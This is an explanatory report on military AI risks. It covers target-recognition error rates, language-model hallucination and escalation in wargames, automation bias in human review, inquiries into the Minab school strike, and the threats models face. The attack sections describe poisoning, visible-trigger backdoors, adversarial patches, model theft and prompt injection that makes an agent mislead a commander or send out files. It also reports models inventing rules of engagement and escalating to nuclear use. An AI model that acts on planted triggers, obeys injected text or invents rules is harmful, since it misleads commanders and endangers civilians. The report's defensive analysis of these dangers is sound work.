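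This is why a single accuracy figure is a poor measure of danger. A test set that is half tanks suits developers, who need many examples, but tanks will be a much smaller share of what a unit sees on a road used by farmers. An officer who has read "95%" in the test report may assume that an alarm is 95% likely to be right, when five in six alarms on that road are false.

A second look by a human analyst helps a great deal if the analyst's mistakes are independent of the software's. If the analyst also catches 95% of real targets and wrongly passes 5% of the others, about 90 true alarms and 25 false ones remain, so 78% are right. But assuming independence is optimistic, because the analyst often looks at the same blurred picture, with a yellow box already drawn round the vehicle. If the analyst makes the same mistakes as the software, the second look removes none of the false alarms.

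### Language models that invent facts and change their answers

A language model writes by choosing one likely word or piece of a word after another. This process does not check the resulting sentence against a record, so an invented grid reference can read as smoothly as a real one.

How often models invent answers depends heavily on the task. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they made up an answer up to 94% of the time. These rates shouldn't be applied directly to GenAI.mil or Maven, because the models tested are more than a year old and the questions test what a model can recall unaided, whereas staff often give a chatbot the document they want summarised.

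When a model makes up a rule, the error may be harder to notice than when it makes up a fact. An officer can check a distance on the map in seconds, but may need a lawyer to find out that a rule of engagement doesn't exist. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark based on military doctrine, found that some models made up rules or constraints when asked to justify an action. The models were more reliable at spotting facts in a scenario, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing competing values or judging whether the expected harm was proportionate.

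Models also make worse decisions when information is missing or contradictory. *WARBENCH* (2026) scored models' decisions in 136 military scenarios on a scale from 0 to 1, both with full information and with part of it hidden. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 0.84 to 0.82 with 20% hidden and to 0.74 with 40% hidden. That decline is modest, but decision quality did not fall in a straight line and eventually collapsed. High levels of contradictory intelligence severely damaged every model's decisions. Contradictory reports are normal in war even when nobody has planted them.

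A language model can also answer the same question differently each time, because it picks among the likely next words partly at random. The best measurement for military questions comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time.

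In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. Agreement ranged from 25% for DeepSeek's model to 72% for Google's Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in at least one run and a non-nuclear option in another. An officer who asks once sees a single answer with a sensible-looking rationale, and no sign that asking again might have produced a different recommendation.

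Consistency alone wouldn't make the advice good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers.

### Do language models escalate?

The worry that language models push crises towards war comes mainly from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had models run invented countries in a wargame. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, most models escalated, some fell into arms races, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Another 2024 study, by Lamparth and colleagues, found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

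The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were presented as descriptions without numbers.

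Claude used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) or escalated further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79%, and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the simulation made an already extreme choice worse. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

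GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a model that seems cautious in an open-ended test could behave very differently when a commander's question includes a deadline.

Jensen and colleagues' results look far milder. The models they tested chose nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model.

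Part of the gap comes from what the two studies count. Payne counts games in which a model used nuclear weapons, and a game lasted about 16 turns on average, with a chance of nuclear use on each turn. If that chance were 2% and the turns were independent, a model would use nuclear weapons in about 28% of games. That is well below 64 to 86%, so the set-up must account for much of the rest. Payne's models had an opponent who fought back, a history of broken promises, and a game to win, while Jensen and colleagues asked isolated multiple-choice questions.

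Neither study compared the models with people facing the same choices, so neither shows that a model is more warlike than a human leader would be. Some of the variation may be sensible, since real nuclear doctrines differ. In Jensen and colleagues' test, the rate of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. No government has announced that it will let a chatbot decide on nuclear use, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision.

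The more realistic danger is in ordinary staff work. A planner might ask a model for five options, the model might suggest threats more readily than concessions, and the commander would then choose from a list that a person would have written differently. These experiments suggest this could happen, but none of them observed a real staff to see whether the model's list changed a decision.

### When AI plans beat human plans

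AI has done well in some trials. Since 2025 the US Air Force has run a series of experiments in Las Vegas, called DASH, in which military personnel and AI tools solve the same planning problems.

The second experiment, in the summer of 2025, involved matching an aircraft and a weapon to a target. An AI tool produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human team produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the AI plans wouldn't have worked. A general involved in the trial gave the example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left the developers too little time to build in checks.

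The third experiment, that September, had a much better result. The best tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met that standard. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account, reports that the team observed no invented facts.

The officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and some participants were quite junior. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people, unlike the software, forgot some of it under pressure. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up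 every spreadsheet and rewritten the text beforehand so that the software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison is also uneven because the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% seems to be for the human participants as a group. Breaking Defense and Henley give no figure for the weaker tools.

Weather had spoiled some of the AI plans in the second experiment. The simulation in the third couldn't fully include weather, so human organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield. The third experiment's result therefore doesn't show that the developers had fixed the problem with clouds.

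The result still matters despite these reservations, because staff officers in a war also face unfamiliar problems while tired and in a hurry, and software that can keep 20 pages of missile data straight is useful to them. A follow-up in May 2026 joined several tools into one process. One Air Force captain said that close to an hour, once enough time for one job, was now enough for five or six, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). The analysis was still under way at the time, and the article gives no error rates.

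### How well do people catch the errors?

Nearly every military use of AI described so far relies on a person to catch mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. It can cause errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm.

The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's correct advice, and it can be just as deadly. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

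Horowitz and Kahn published an experiment on both tendencies in 2024, using a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They practised five times, then judged ten aircraft in partly obscured pictures, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After their first answer, most received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

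In the survey, people with a little experience of AI tended to trust the machine too much, a pattern also seen among beginners in other fields, while those with more experience judged it more accurately. A short introductory course could therefore leave a soldier more trusting than before, though the survey didn't test any course.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. To measure bias, they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer on the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer. The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these cases and the civilians in 9.0%. The cadets stuck with a wrong answer despite correct advice in 44.4% of cases, and the civilians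 in 45.1%.

The first pair of figures understates how common automation bias was, because the total includes cases in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. When the AI was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill.

The cadets were harder to mislead but no better at accepting help. In this experiment, rejecting help was a much more common mistake than being misled, contrary to what most writing on military AI suggests.

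The study does not establish that officers will catch most of Maven's errors. The cadets were students who answered a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They were also far better than the civilians at recognising the aircraft, with 77% correct in practice against 52%, which is barely better than chance. The statistical model adjusts for this difference but may not remove its effect entirely. Kahn and colleagues call for studies of sergeants and mid-career officers, who are closer to the people approving strikes.

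Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers called the source extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they called it still in testing (4.6%). Trusting a tested source more is sensible if the label is true. But if a program office calls a system "tested" after trying it only in the desert, the same habit will make soldiers in the forest more likely to believe the system.

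The experiment also couldn't reproduce routine, because it covered only ten aircraft in 15 minutes, while an operator might approve targets night after night. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. Improving a model can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch, although there will be fewer of them.

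Speed adds to the problem, because if software produces more targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, each target gets less checking. If 20 people shared the review of 1,000 targets over 24 hours without a break, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on Project Maven for a capacity of 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, the same 20 people would have less than six minutes for each. The real numbers of reviewers are not public, and planners may check many targets long before a war begins.

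The standard historical example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Ten days later a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) reports that the inquiry into the Tornado's loss found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. The Patriot ran on rules that programmers had written rather than a trained model, but the case is relevant because a human crew was present and did not stop the launch.

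*Algorithmic Fratricide* argues that a similar fault would now spread further, because every unit running the same model would have it. That seems right, and sharing a model also weakens the common safeguard of having a second system confirm a target. If two drones run the same software, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two independent systems.

### What inquiries have found about civilian deaths

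Laboratory error rates do not reveal how many civilians have died because of AI, and official inquiries have so far provided little help.

In Gaza, the dispute is mostly about Lavender, the system Israel used to identify suspected fighters. Early press reports said that operators had only seconds to review each name. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think this was probably incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the base-rate calculation applies directly. Lowering the required confidence produces more names, and more of them will be wrong, however long reviewers have to check each one. These accounts come from journalism and commentary, and no official inquiry seems to have published a finding on whether Lavender caused particular deaths in Gaza.

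More is known about the strike on the school in Minab, although the Pentagon's report on it is still secret. The Pentagon began investigating in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Citing Bloomberg, DeCamp (2026) wrote in *Report: Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that by October officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, and that the United States had still not admitted responsibility. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, somewhat fewer than other estimates, and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

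凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of US press reports from September on the Pentagon investigators' leaked findings, lists flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI as causes of the strike on an Iranian school. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. US analysts noticed and recorded the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about a target. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

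These reports strengthen the case that AI contributed, which was weak when officials spoke only of human error, but they don't establish how much it contributed. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision, and both accounts can be true. A recommendation based on an old record would be a different kind of failure from the recogniser's mistake in the forest, because the software could have processed the record as designed.

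If the leaked account is right, the staff made an error of omission by assuming the record was sound because Maven had not flagged a problem. The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of error because participants could change an answer only after receiving a suggestion. The experiment is the best evidence that future officers resist automation bias, but it doesn't cover the form of that bias that may have mattered most at Minab.

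Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software that compares target records with recent satellite images might well have detected the football pitch, but it would still have missed the analysts' 2019 note unless someone had connected it to the system that held the note.

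## How can an enemy make a military AI system fail?

An enemy can deliberately cause many of the failures that also happen by accident. An adversarial attack manipulates a model's data, inputs or outputs to make it fail or leak information. In 2022, Starck and colleagues sorted these attacks into four classes: poisoning the training data, evading the finished model with altered inputs, reverse engineering the model, and inferring what data its developers used. The US standards agency NIST (2025) still uses broadly similar categories but also covers language models, which have some further weaknesses.

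### Poisoning the training data

To poison a model, an attacker needs some influence over the data that its developers collect. The attack takes place before fielding, or later when the developers retrain the model. An enemy can do this without breaking into a computer, because it controls what its own vehicles look like and can therefore influence the data collected on them.

Starck and colleagues imagine an enemy that paints a red star on every armoured vehicle it thinks is under surveillance. The recogniser then learns to associate red stars with enemy armoured vehicles. When war starts, the enemy removes the stars and the recogniser misses the vehicles. The enemy can also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the recogniser flags them as targets. Starck and colleagues compare this to the ghost army that the Allies invented before the Normandy landings to mislead German analysts.

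With the red star, the enemy would deliberately cause the same kind of mistake that the desert paint caused by accident, and testing on pictures from the same collection would fail to reveal it for the same reason. But the enemy would have to keep the stars on nearly all its vehicles while the pictures were being collected, and enough older pictures without stars could make the plan fail.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. A poisoned recogniser might find ordinary tanks reliably but label any tank with a certain marking as a lorry. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of poisoning in military recognisers, treats a visible patch that acts as the trigger as the realistic form of attack. It dismisses attacks that add invisible noise to the training images, since armed forces guard their data and cameras closely, and it expects testers to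 notice a model that always fails on one type of vehicle. Research on visible triggers is at an early stage, according to *CIS-BA* (2025), although one group has already made a backdoor work with a T-shirt as the trigger.

Testing cannot rule out a backdoor. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a National Academies review for the US Air Force, concluded that nobody can test every possible trigger. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a three-word trigger could be any of 125 trillion phrases, and trying a million per second would take about four years. The National Academies also warn that retraining a model on data from the field gives the enemy another chance to influence it.

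### How few documents it takes

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to describe the threat by the share of training text an attacker controlled, such as 0.1%. Large models seemed safer because they train on more text, so an attacker would need to plant more of it to reach the same share.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents an attack needs by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable numbers (parameters). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every size of model with 250, even though those made up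 only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required 0.1% of that text, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The planted behaviour was more dangerous here because the model obeyed harmful requests it would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

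The result may not apply to behaviours subtler than producing gibberish. Training an agent to leak files only in certain situations, for example, might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a behaviour planted in the first round of training survives the safety training that commercial models go through, and earlier studies have had conflicting results on this question. In a related test, further training on clean text gradually weakened the planted behaviour. Leading commercial models also probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

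The study shows that the size of the training set is little protection against planted behaviours, since any intelligence service, and many hobbyists, could publish a few hundred web pages. It doesn't show that an enemy could plant a useful behaviour in Claude or ChatGPT.

### Evading a finished model

Evasion attacks target a system that is already in use, and the attacker only has to control something that the system's sensors will pick up. Starck and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which colour changes too small for people to see made a model label a panda as a gibbon with high confidence. In their simpler military example, an enemy learns that a recogniser was trained on tanks in desert paint, so it repaints its own tanks for woodland.

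The panda trick requires changing the image inside the computer, and an enemy who could do that to a drone's video could also do more direct damage. For weapons, it matters more whether a printed or painted pattern works on a real vehicle.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at the research institute RAND tested whether printed patches could fool image-recognition models. A drone filmed a Jeep driving around a remote property, with and without the patches, and three models analysed the video. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the models. When they added the patches digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed patches worked only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could not capture the pattern clearly from higher up. They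 estimated that fooling surveillance aircraft at realistic distances would take patches at least as large as football fields.

They also calculated that a patch that hid a moving vehicle in 99% of video frames would still reveal it once every 3.3 seconds, the length of 100 frames at 30 frames per second. This is too optimistic for the defender because it treats the failures as evenly spaced. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so the patch could hide the vehicle for much longer and then fail on several frames in a row.

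A newer test got patches to work from higher up. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) filmed real cars with printed patches on and around them, from a height of about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres. In digital tests, strips around the car worked best, cutting the recogniser's confidence by up to 85.5% on average. Outdoors, the same kind of strip left one car with 43% of its original confidence score and another with 75%. A roof patch did better, leaving 20 to 34% at 40 metres. From the drone, the figure ranged from 21 to 75%, depending on the car and the light.

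This shows that RAND's 100 feet is not a general limit, since patch size and camera quality also matter. But Woo and Lee also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the recogniser, and they tested an old one. A lower confidence score also doesn't always mean that the recogniser misses the car. In the digital tests, even a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, presumably because it covered part of the car.

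Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) had less success in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They photographed toy-sized die-cast vehicles from distances that imitated altitudes of about 21 to 49 metres, and none of their 21 attempts worked. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 13.3%, because at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. The success rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the experiment can't show whether the pattern lost any of its effect in print. Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles.

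Their simulations are more informative. The attack's success rate against one image-analysis model fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. On the same 24 pictures, patterns designed for a single picture succeeded every time, while a pattern that had to work on every vehicle, altitude and position succeeded 42% of the time. This helps explain why demonstrations in research papers look so impressive. A real enemy would need the more general kind of pattern, because it doesn't choose when or from where a drone takes its picture.

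*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) similarly warns that camouflage designed in a simulator may be hard to use directly on real vehicles.

### Attacks on drones that follow a target

Attacks on small drones have worked better than attacks on distant surveillance cameras. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports tests on three consumer drones that use a camera to follow a target. Without inside knowledge of the software, the researchers used a visual pattern to draw the drones in too close. In their demonstrations, one drone was caught in a net and another crashed.

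*Banshee* (2026) used sound to disturb a drone's stabilised camera, which made the tracking software switch to a different target. This worked in 79.1% of trials on average, across bench tests and flights. Against the built-in tracking of an industrial-grade drone, whose software the researchers could not inspect, it worked in 60% of flight trials.

These tests were closer to real use than a digital test because the researchers attacked finished products. However, the drones were not military, and a printed pattern can fool a following drone more easily than it can fool an aircraft several kilometres away.

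### Copying the model

To reverse engineer a model, an enemy usually needs to send it inputs and observe its outputs. This can begin once the enemy can interact with a fielded system, or after the enemy captures a drone or breaks into a network where the model is stored. In the armoured-vehicle example, the enemy sends out different types of vehicle and records which ones provoke a response.

That would be slow, and the results would be hard to interpret. If nothing happens, the recogniser may have missed the vehicle, an analyst may have rejected the alarm, or the commander may have had a better target. A captured drone avoids these problems, because the enemy can show it thousands of pictures in a workshop.

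Copying a model helps an enemy mainly by making evasion easier to plan. Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the model helps an attacker, using a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time before any attack.

| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Neither the model's design nor its training data | 18% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
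| The design and the training data | 10% |
| Everything, including the model's adjustable numbers | 8% |

Secrecy therefore helped, but an attacker who had never seen the model could still ruin its accuracy, because patterns that fool one model often fool others. The experiment was digital and used a simple model, so the figures may not apply to Maven. Inside knowledge seems to matter more for physical patterns. In the *FlyTrap* tests, the pattern that transferred best to unfamiliar models did so at a rate of only 18.2%.

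An enemy can also steal the file that contains the model's weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, also at RAND, identified 38 ways to do this, including using stolen login details and exploiting known software flaws that nobody has fixed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* treats theft through a network flaw as ordinary cybersecurity and leaves it off the list of attacks particular to AI, but the loss harms an army just as much.

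### Finding out what the model trained on

An inference attack requires the same access as reverse engineering, but the attacker wants to learn about the training data. Starck and colleagues give the example of a recogniser trained on classified pictures of an enemy's new weapon. If the enemy discovers this, it learns that its weapon is no longer secret. Because the attack exposes intelligence rather than making the recogniser miss a target, it is useful in peacetime as well as in war.

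The attack usually checks whether a particular picture was in the training data, and the enemy would not have the classified picture. But the enemy could show its own photographs of the weapon to a captured recogniser. If the recogniser identifies the weapon by name, the enemy learns without any mathematics that the training data included pictures of it.

The National Academies warn that related attacks, which try to reconstruct training data, can work even with limited access to a model. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that language models could leak personal data in this way. No public experiment seems to have measured either kind of leak on a military recogniser, so the evidence for this class of attack is weaker than for evasion.

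### Hidden instructions in documents

Starck and colleagues wrote before soldiers had chatbots, and their list doesn't include prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a language model will process. The attacker only needs to get some text into the model's input, perhaps through an email, a web page or a document that soldiers capture. The attack works after fielding and doesn't require direct access to the model or its training data.

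This attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, without a firm boundary between instructions and information. Developers train models to ignore commands inside documents, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't prevent it entirely.

The armoured-vehicle recogniser doesn't take instructions from text, so this attack wouldn't affect it directly. But a chatbot might combine its detections with intelligence reports to write a summary for the commander. A planted report could lead the chatbot to describe the vehicles as farm machinery, misleading the commander even though the recogniser had found every tank. The consequences can be worse with an agent, because it might send files to an outside address before anyone reads its work.

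*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists prompt injection and the misuse of agents' tools among the threats to AI systems in use. The report comes from a company that sells security products, and its list doesn't show how often each kind of attack succeeds. The Pentagon does not seem to have published any success rates for attacks on its own agents.

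Cody (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, argues that each new user, login and software connection gives foreign intelligence services another place to probe. Cody also expects people to become careless with a tool they use every day. The article gives no example of a serious breach of GenAI.mil, but the point about new places to probe is hard to dispute.

### Bought models and their suppliers

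An army that buys a commercial model has little control over how the company trained it. The AI Now Institute points out that commercial and military models are not properly separate, so someone could in principle plant text on the public web that changes how a staff officer's planning tool behaves. The army couldn't fix this by guarding its own data, because the poisoning would have happened years earlier at another organisation.

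Attackers can also target suppliers further down the chain. Souly and colleagues note that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical this would be. The National Academies also identify open-source software as a risk, since an adversary may have contributed some of the code. In the armoured-vehicle example, a labelling firm could label certain tanks as lorries without the army noticing. This requires more access than painting red stars, but it lets the attacker choose exactly which pictures to change.

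Buyers of a model may also be slow to learn of a weakness in it. Security teams use shared catalogues to track flaws in ordinary software, but AI still lacks clear standards for deciding what belongs in them, according to *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026).

Ordinary hacking may be a bigger danger than any attack designed for AI. The National Academies concluded that the most likely risks come from break-ins that give an enemy access to the data, the model or its output. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) likewise finds that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, provided the attacker already has access. That access can be difficult to get, but an intruder who reached a target database wouldn't need to fool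 a model. Changing a few records could be enough, as the outdated entry for the Minab school suggests.

### Do these attacks work outside the laboratory?

Experts disagree about how worried armies should be. Saltini, writing for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, thinks adversaries are probably already working on ways to exploit military AI. One of her reasons is that attacking an AI system often takes less money and expertise than building one. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are a smaller risk to the Pentagon than academic papers suggest.

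According to *SABER*, an undated programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA concluded that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown" and set up a red team to investigate them.

Some of this disagreement comes from treating very different attacks as one problem. The tests on vehicles show that printed patches are difficult to use against a distant camera, so RAND's scepticism seems justified there. Saltini's point about low cost fits prompt injection and poisoned web pages much better, since both can begin with publishing text. The attacker still has to get a model to read the text and act on it.

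DARPA's statement still seems to hold for military systems, at least judging by public evidence. It would be too cautious for commercial drones, because researchers with no access to the drones' software have now made finished products follow the wrong target or crash. That should concern any army that uses similar drones.

RAND's reassurance also applies only to attempts to hide something, because Zhang and colleagues didn't study decoys or attackers who had already entered the network. The National Academies make a related assumption. They call attacks that need free access to a model impractical against well-protected systems, although they accept that an attack developed on one model may work on another.

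The lack of known attacks on military AI in war is weak evidence that none has happened. An enemy with a working attack has good reason to hide it, and an army that discovers one will probably classify the details.

### Camouflage, decoys and jamming

Even an attack that works may not be worth using if an older method is cheaper. A camouflage net can hide a tank from human analysts and from both current and later recognition software. A printed patch may fool only one model, and its colourful pattern can attract people's attention. *VFACamou* (2026) describes clothing patterns meant to fool both software and people, because people can easily spot earlier designs.

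Zhang and colleagues tested old and new methods of attack on software that identifies who is speaking in a recording. The software was right 82% of the time on unaltered clips and 70% after a sophisticated adversarial attack. Adding static reduced its accuracy to 56%, and lowering the quality of the recording reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair because the sophisticated attack was designed to fool transcription software, but the crude methods needed no knowledge of the model.

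In one simulation, placing a cheap metal reflector on each vehicle cut a radar recogniser's accuracy score from 57% to 32%. After retraining, the score recovered to 56%. Even without retraining, the reflectors would have attracted attention because they appear as bright spots on radar.

Decoys could be more effective because real targets are rare. The recogniser described earlier raised 95 true alarms and 495 false ones among 10,000 vehicles. If the enemy adds 500 inflatable tanks and the recogniser flags 95% of them, as it would real ones, it raises 475 more false alarms, and the share of alarms that are right falls from 16% to 9%. Analysts then have nearly twice as many alarms to check, even though the enemy hasn't hidden any tanks.

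An enemy can also combine old and new methods. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, as in Swanson's example, without altering the model. The enemy then only has to fool the software, not an operator who might recognise an inflatable tank or a strange pattern on a roof.

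## How are weaknesses looked for before a system is fielded?

A team can start looking for weaknesses before there is any software to test, by working out on paper what might go wrong. For example, a drone might attack an inflatable tank, or a database might still list a school as a barracks. Other methods need a trained model, a complete system or soldiers to operate it, and they find faults that nobody foresaw.

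### Working backwards from the accident

Traditional safety engineering asks which part might break and how often. That works for a fuel pump, but a recogniser that mistakes a tractor for a tank hasn't broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, instead treats an accident as a failure of control. The underlying theory describes people and machines together as a control structure and looks for safety problems there, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains. Suppose a brigade uses the armoured-vehicle recogniser to direct artillery. The analysis would run as follows:

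1. Name the loss, here the death of civilians.
2. Name the hazard that could lead to it, here guns aimed at something other than an enemy armoured vehicle.
3. Draw who controls what. The recogniser sends detections to an analyst, the analyst recommends targets to an officer, and the officer orders the guns to fire. The drawing also shows what information each of them gets back.
4. Take each control action and ask how it could cause the hazard. Someone might take it when they shouldn't, fail to take it, take it too early or too late, or stop too soon or carry on too long.
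5. Work out why a competent person or working software would do that, and write a rule that prevents it.

An officer might give the order to fire ten minutes after the drone took the picture, when the tank has left and a bus has stopped in the same place. The recogniser and the analyst both identified the tank correctly, and the officer followed procedure, but the screen didn't show how old the picture was. The team could then require a new picture before anyone fires if the last one is more than two minutes old. Testers can check whether the screen shows the picture's age and whether officers notice it.

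The same steps work for other kinds of AI. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) applies them to a language-processing system. Thomas (2024) describes their use before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft flown by AI agents. Separate programmes had built the aircraft and the agents. The aircraft limited the agent's commands and disabled the agent beyond set speeds and altitudes, the agent could disable itself, and a remote pilot could disable it at any time. STPA prompts the team to ask how these safeguards interact, even if each seems sensible alone. For instance, the team would ask who is flying in the second after the agent disables itself.

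STPA can also find hazards that a risk matrix misses. A matrix scores each danger by probability and severity, so people tend to overlook anything they can't quantify, according to *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021). At Minab, an STPA team would have had to ask how planners learn that a building's use has changed. The drawing should reveal missing links, such as the one that kept the analysts' 2019 note from reaching the planners. The gap is easy to see in hindsight, and a real team might have missed it.

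The method doesn't produce failure rates, and it won't reveal that a particular model confuses tan trailers with tanks. It takes time to learn, and the results depend on who takes part. It also doesn't seem to be routine for AI yet. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), a US defence webinar, presented it as part of a future approach to safety certification. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the leading AI companies don't describe any structured method of hazard analysis in detail.

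### Testing the model, the system and the people

Once a model exists, testers can start with the model alone, then move to the complete system, and then to the system in the hands of its users. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the main US rules for operational testing, the realistic trials that inform a fielding decision. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives guidance on earlier tests, done during development.

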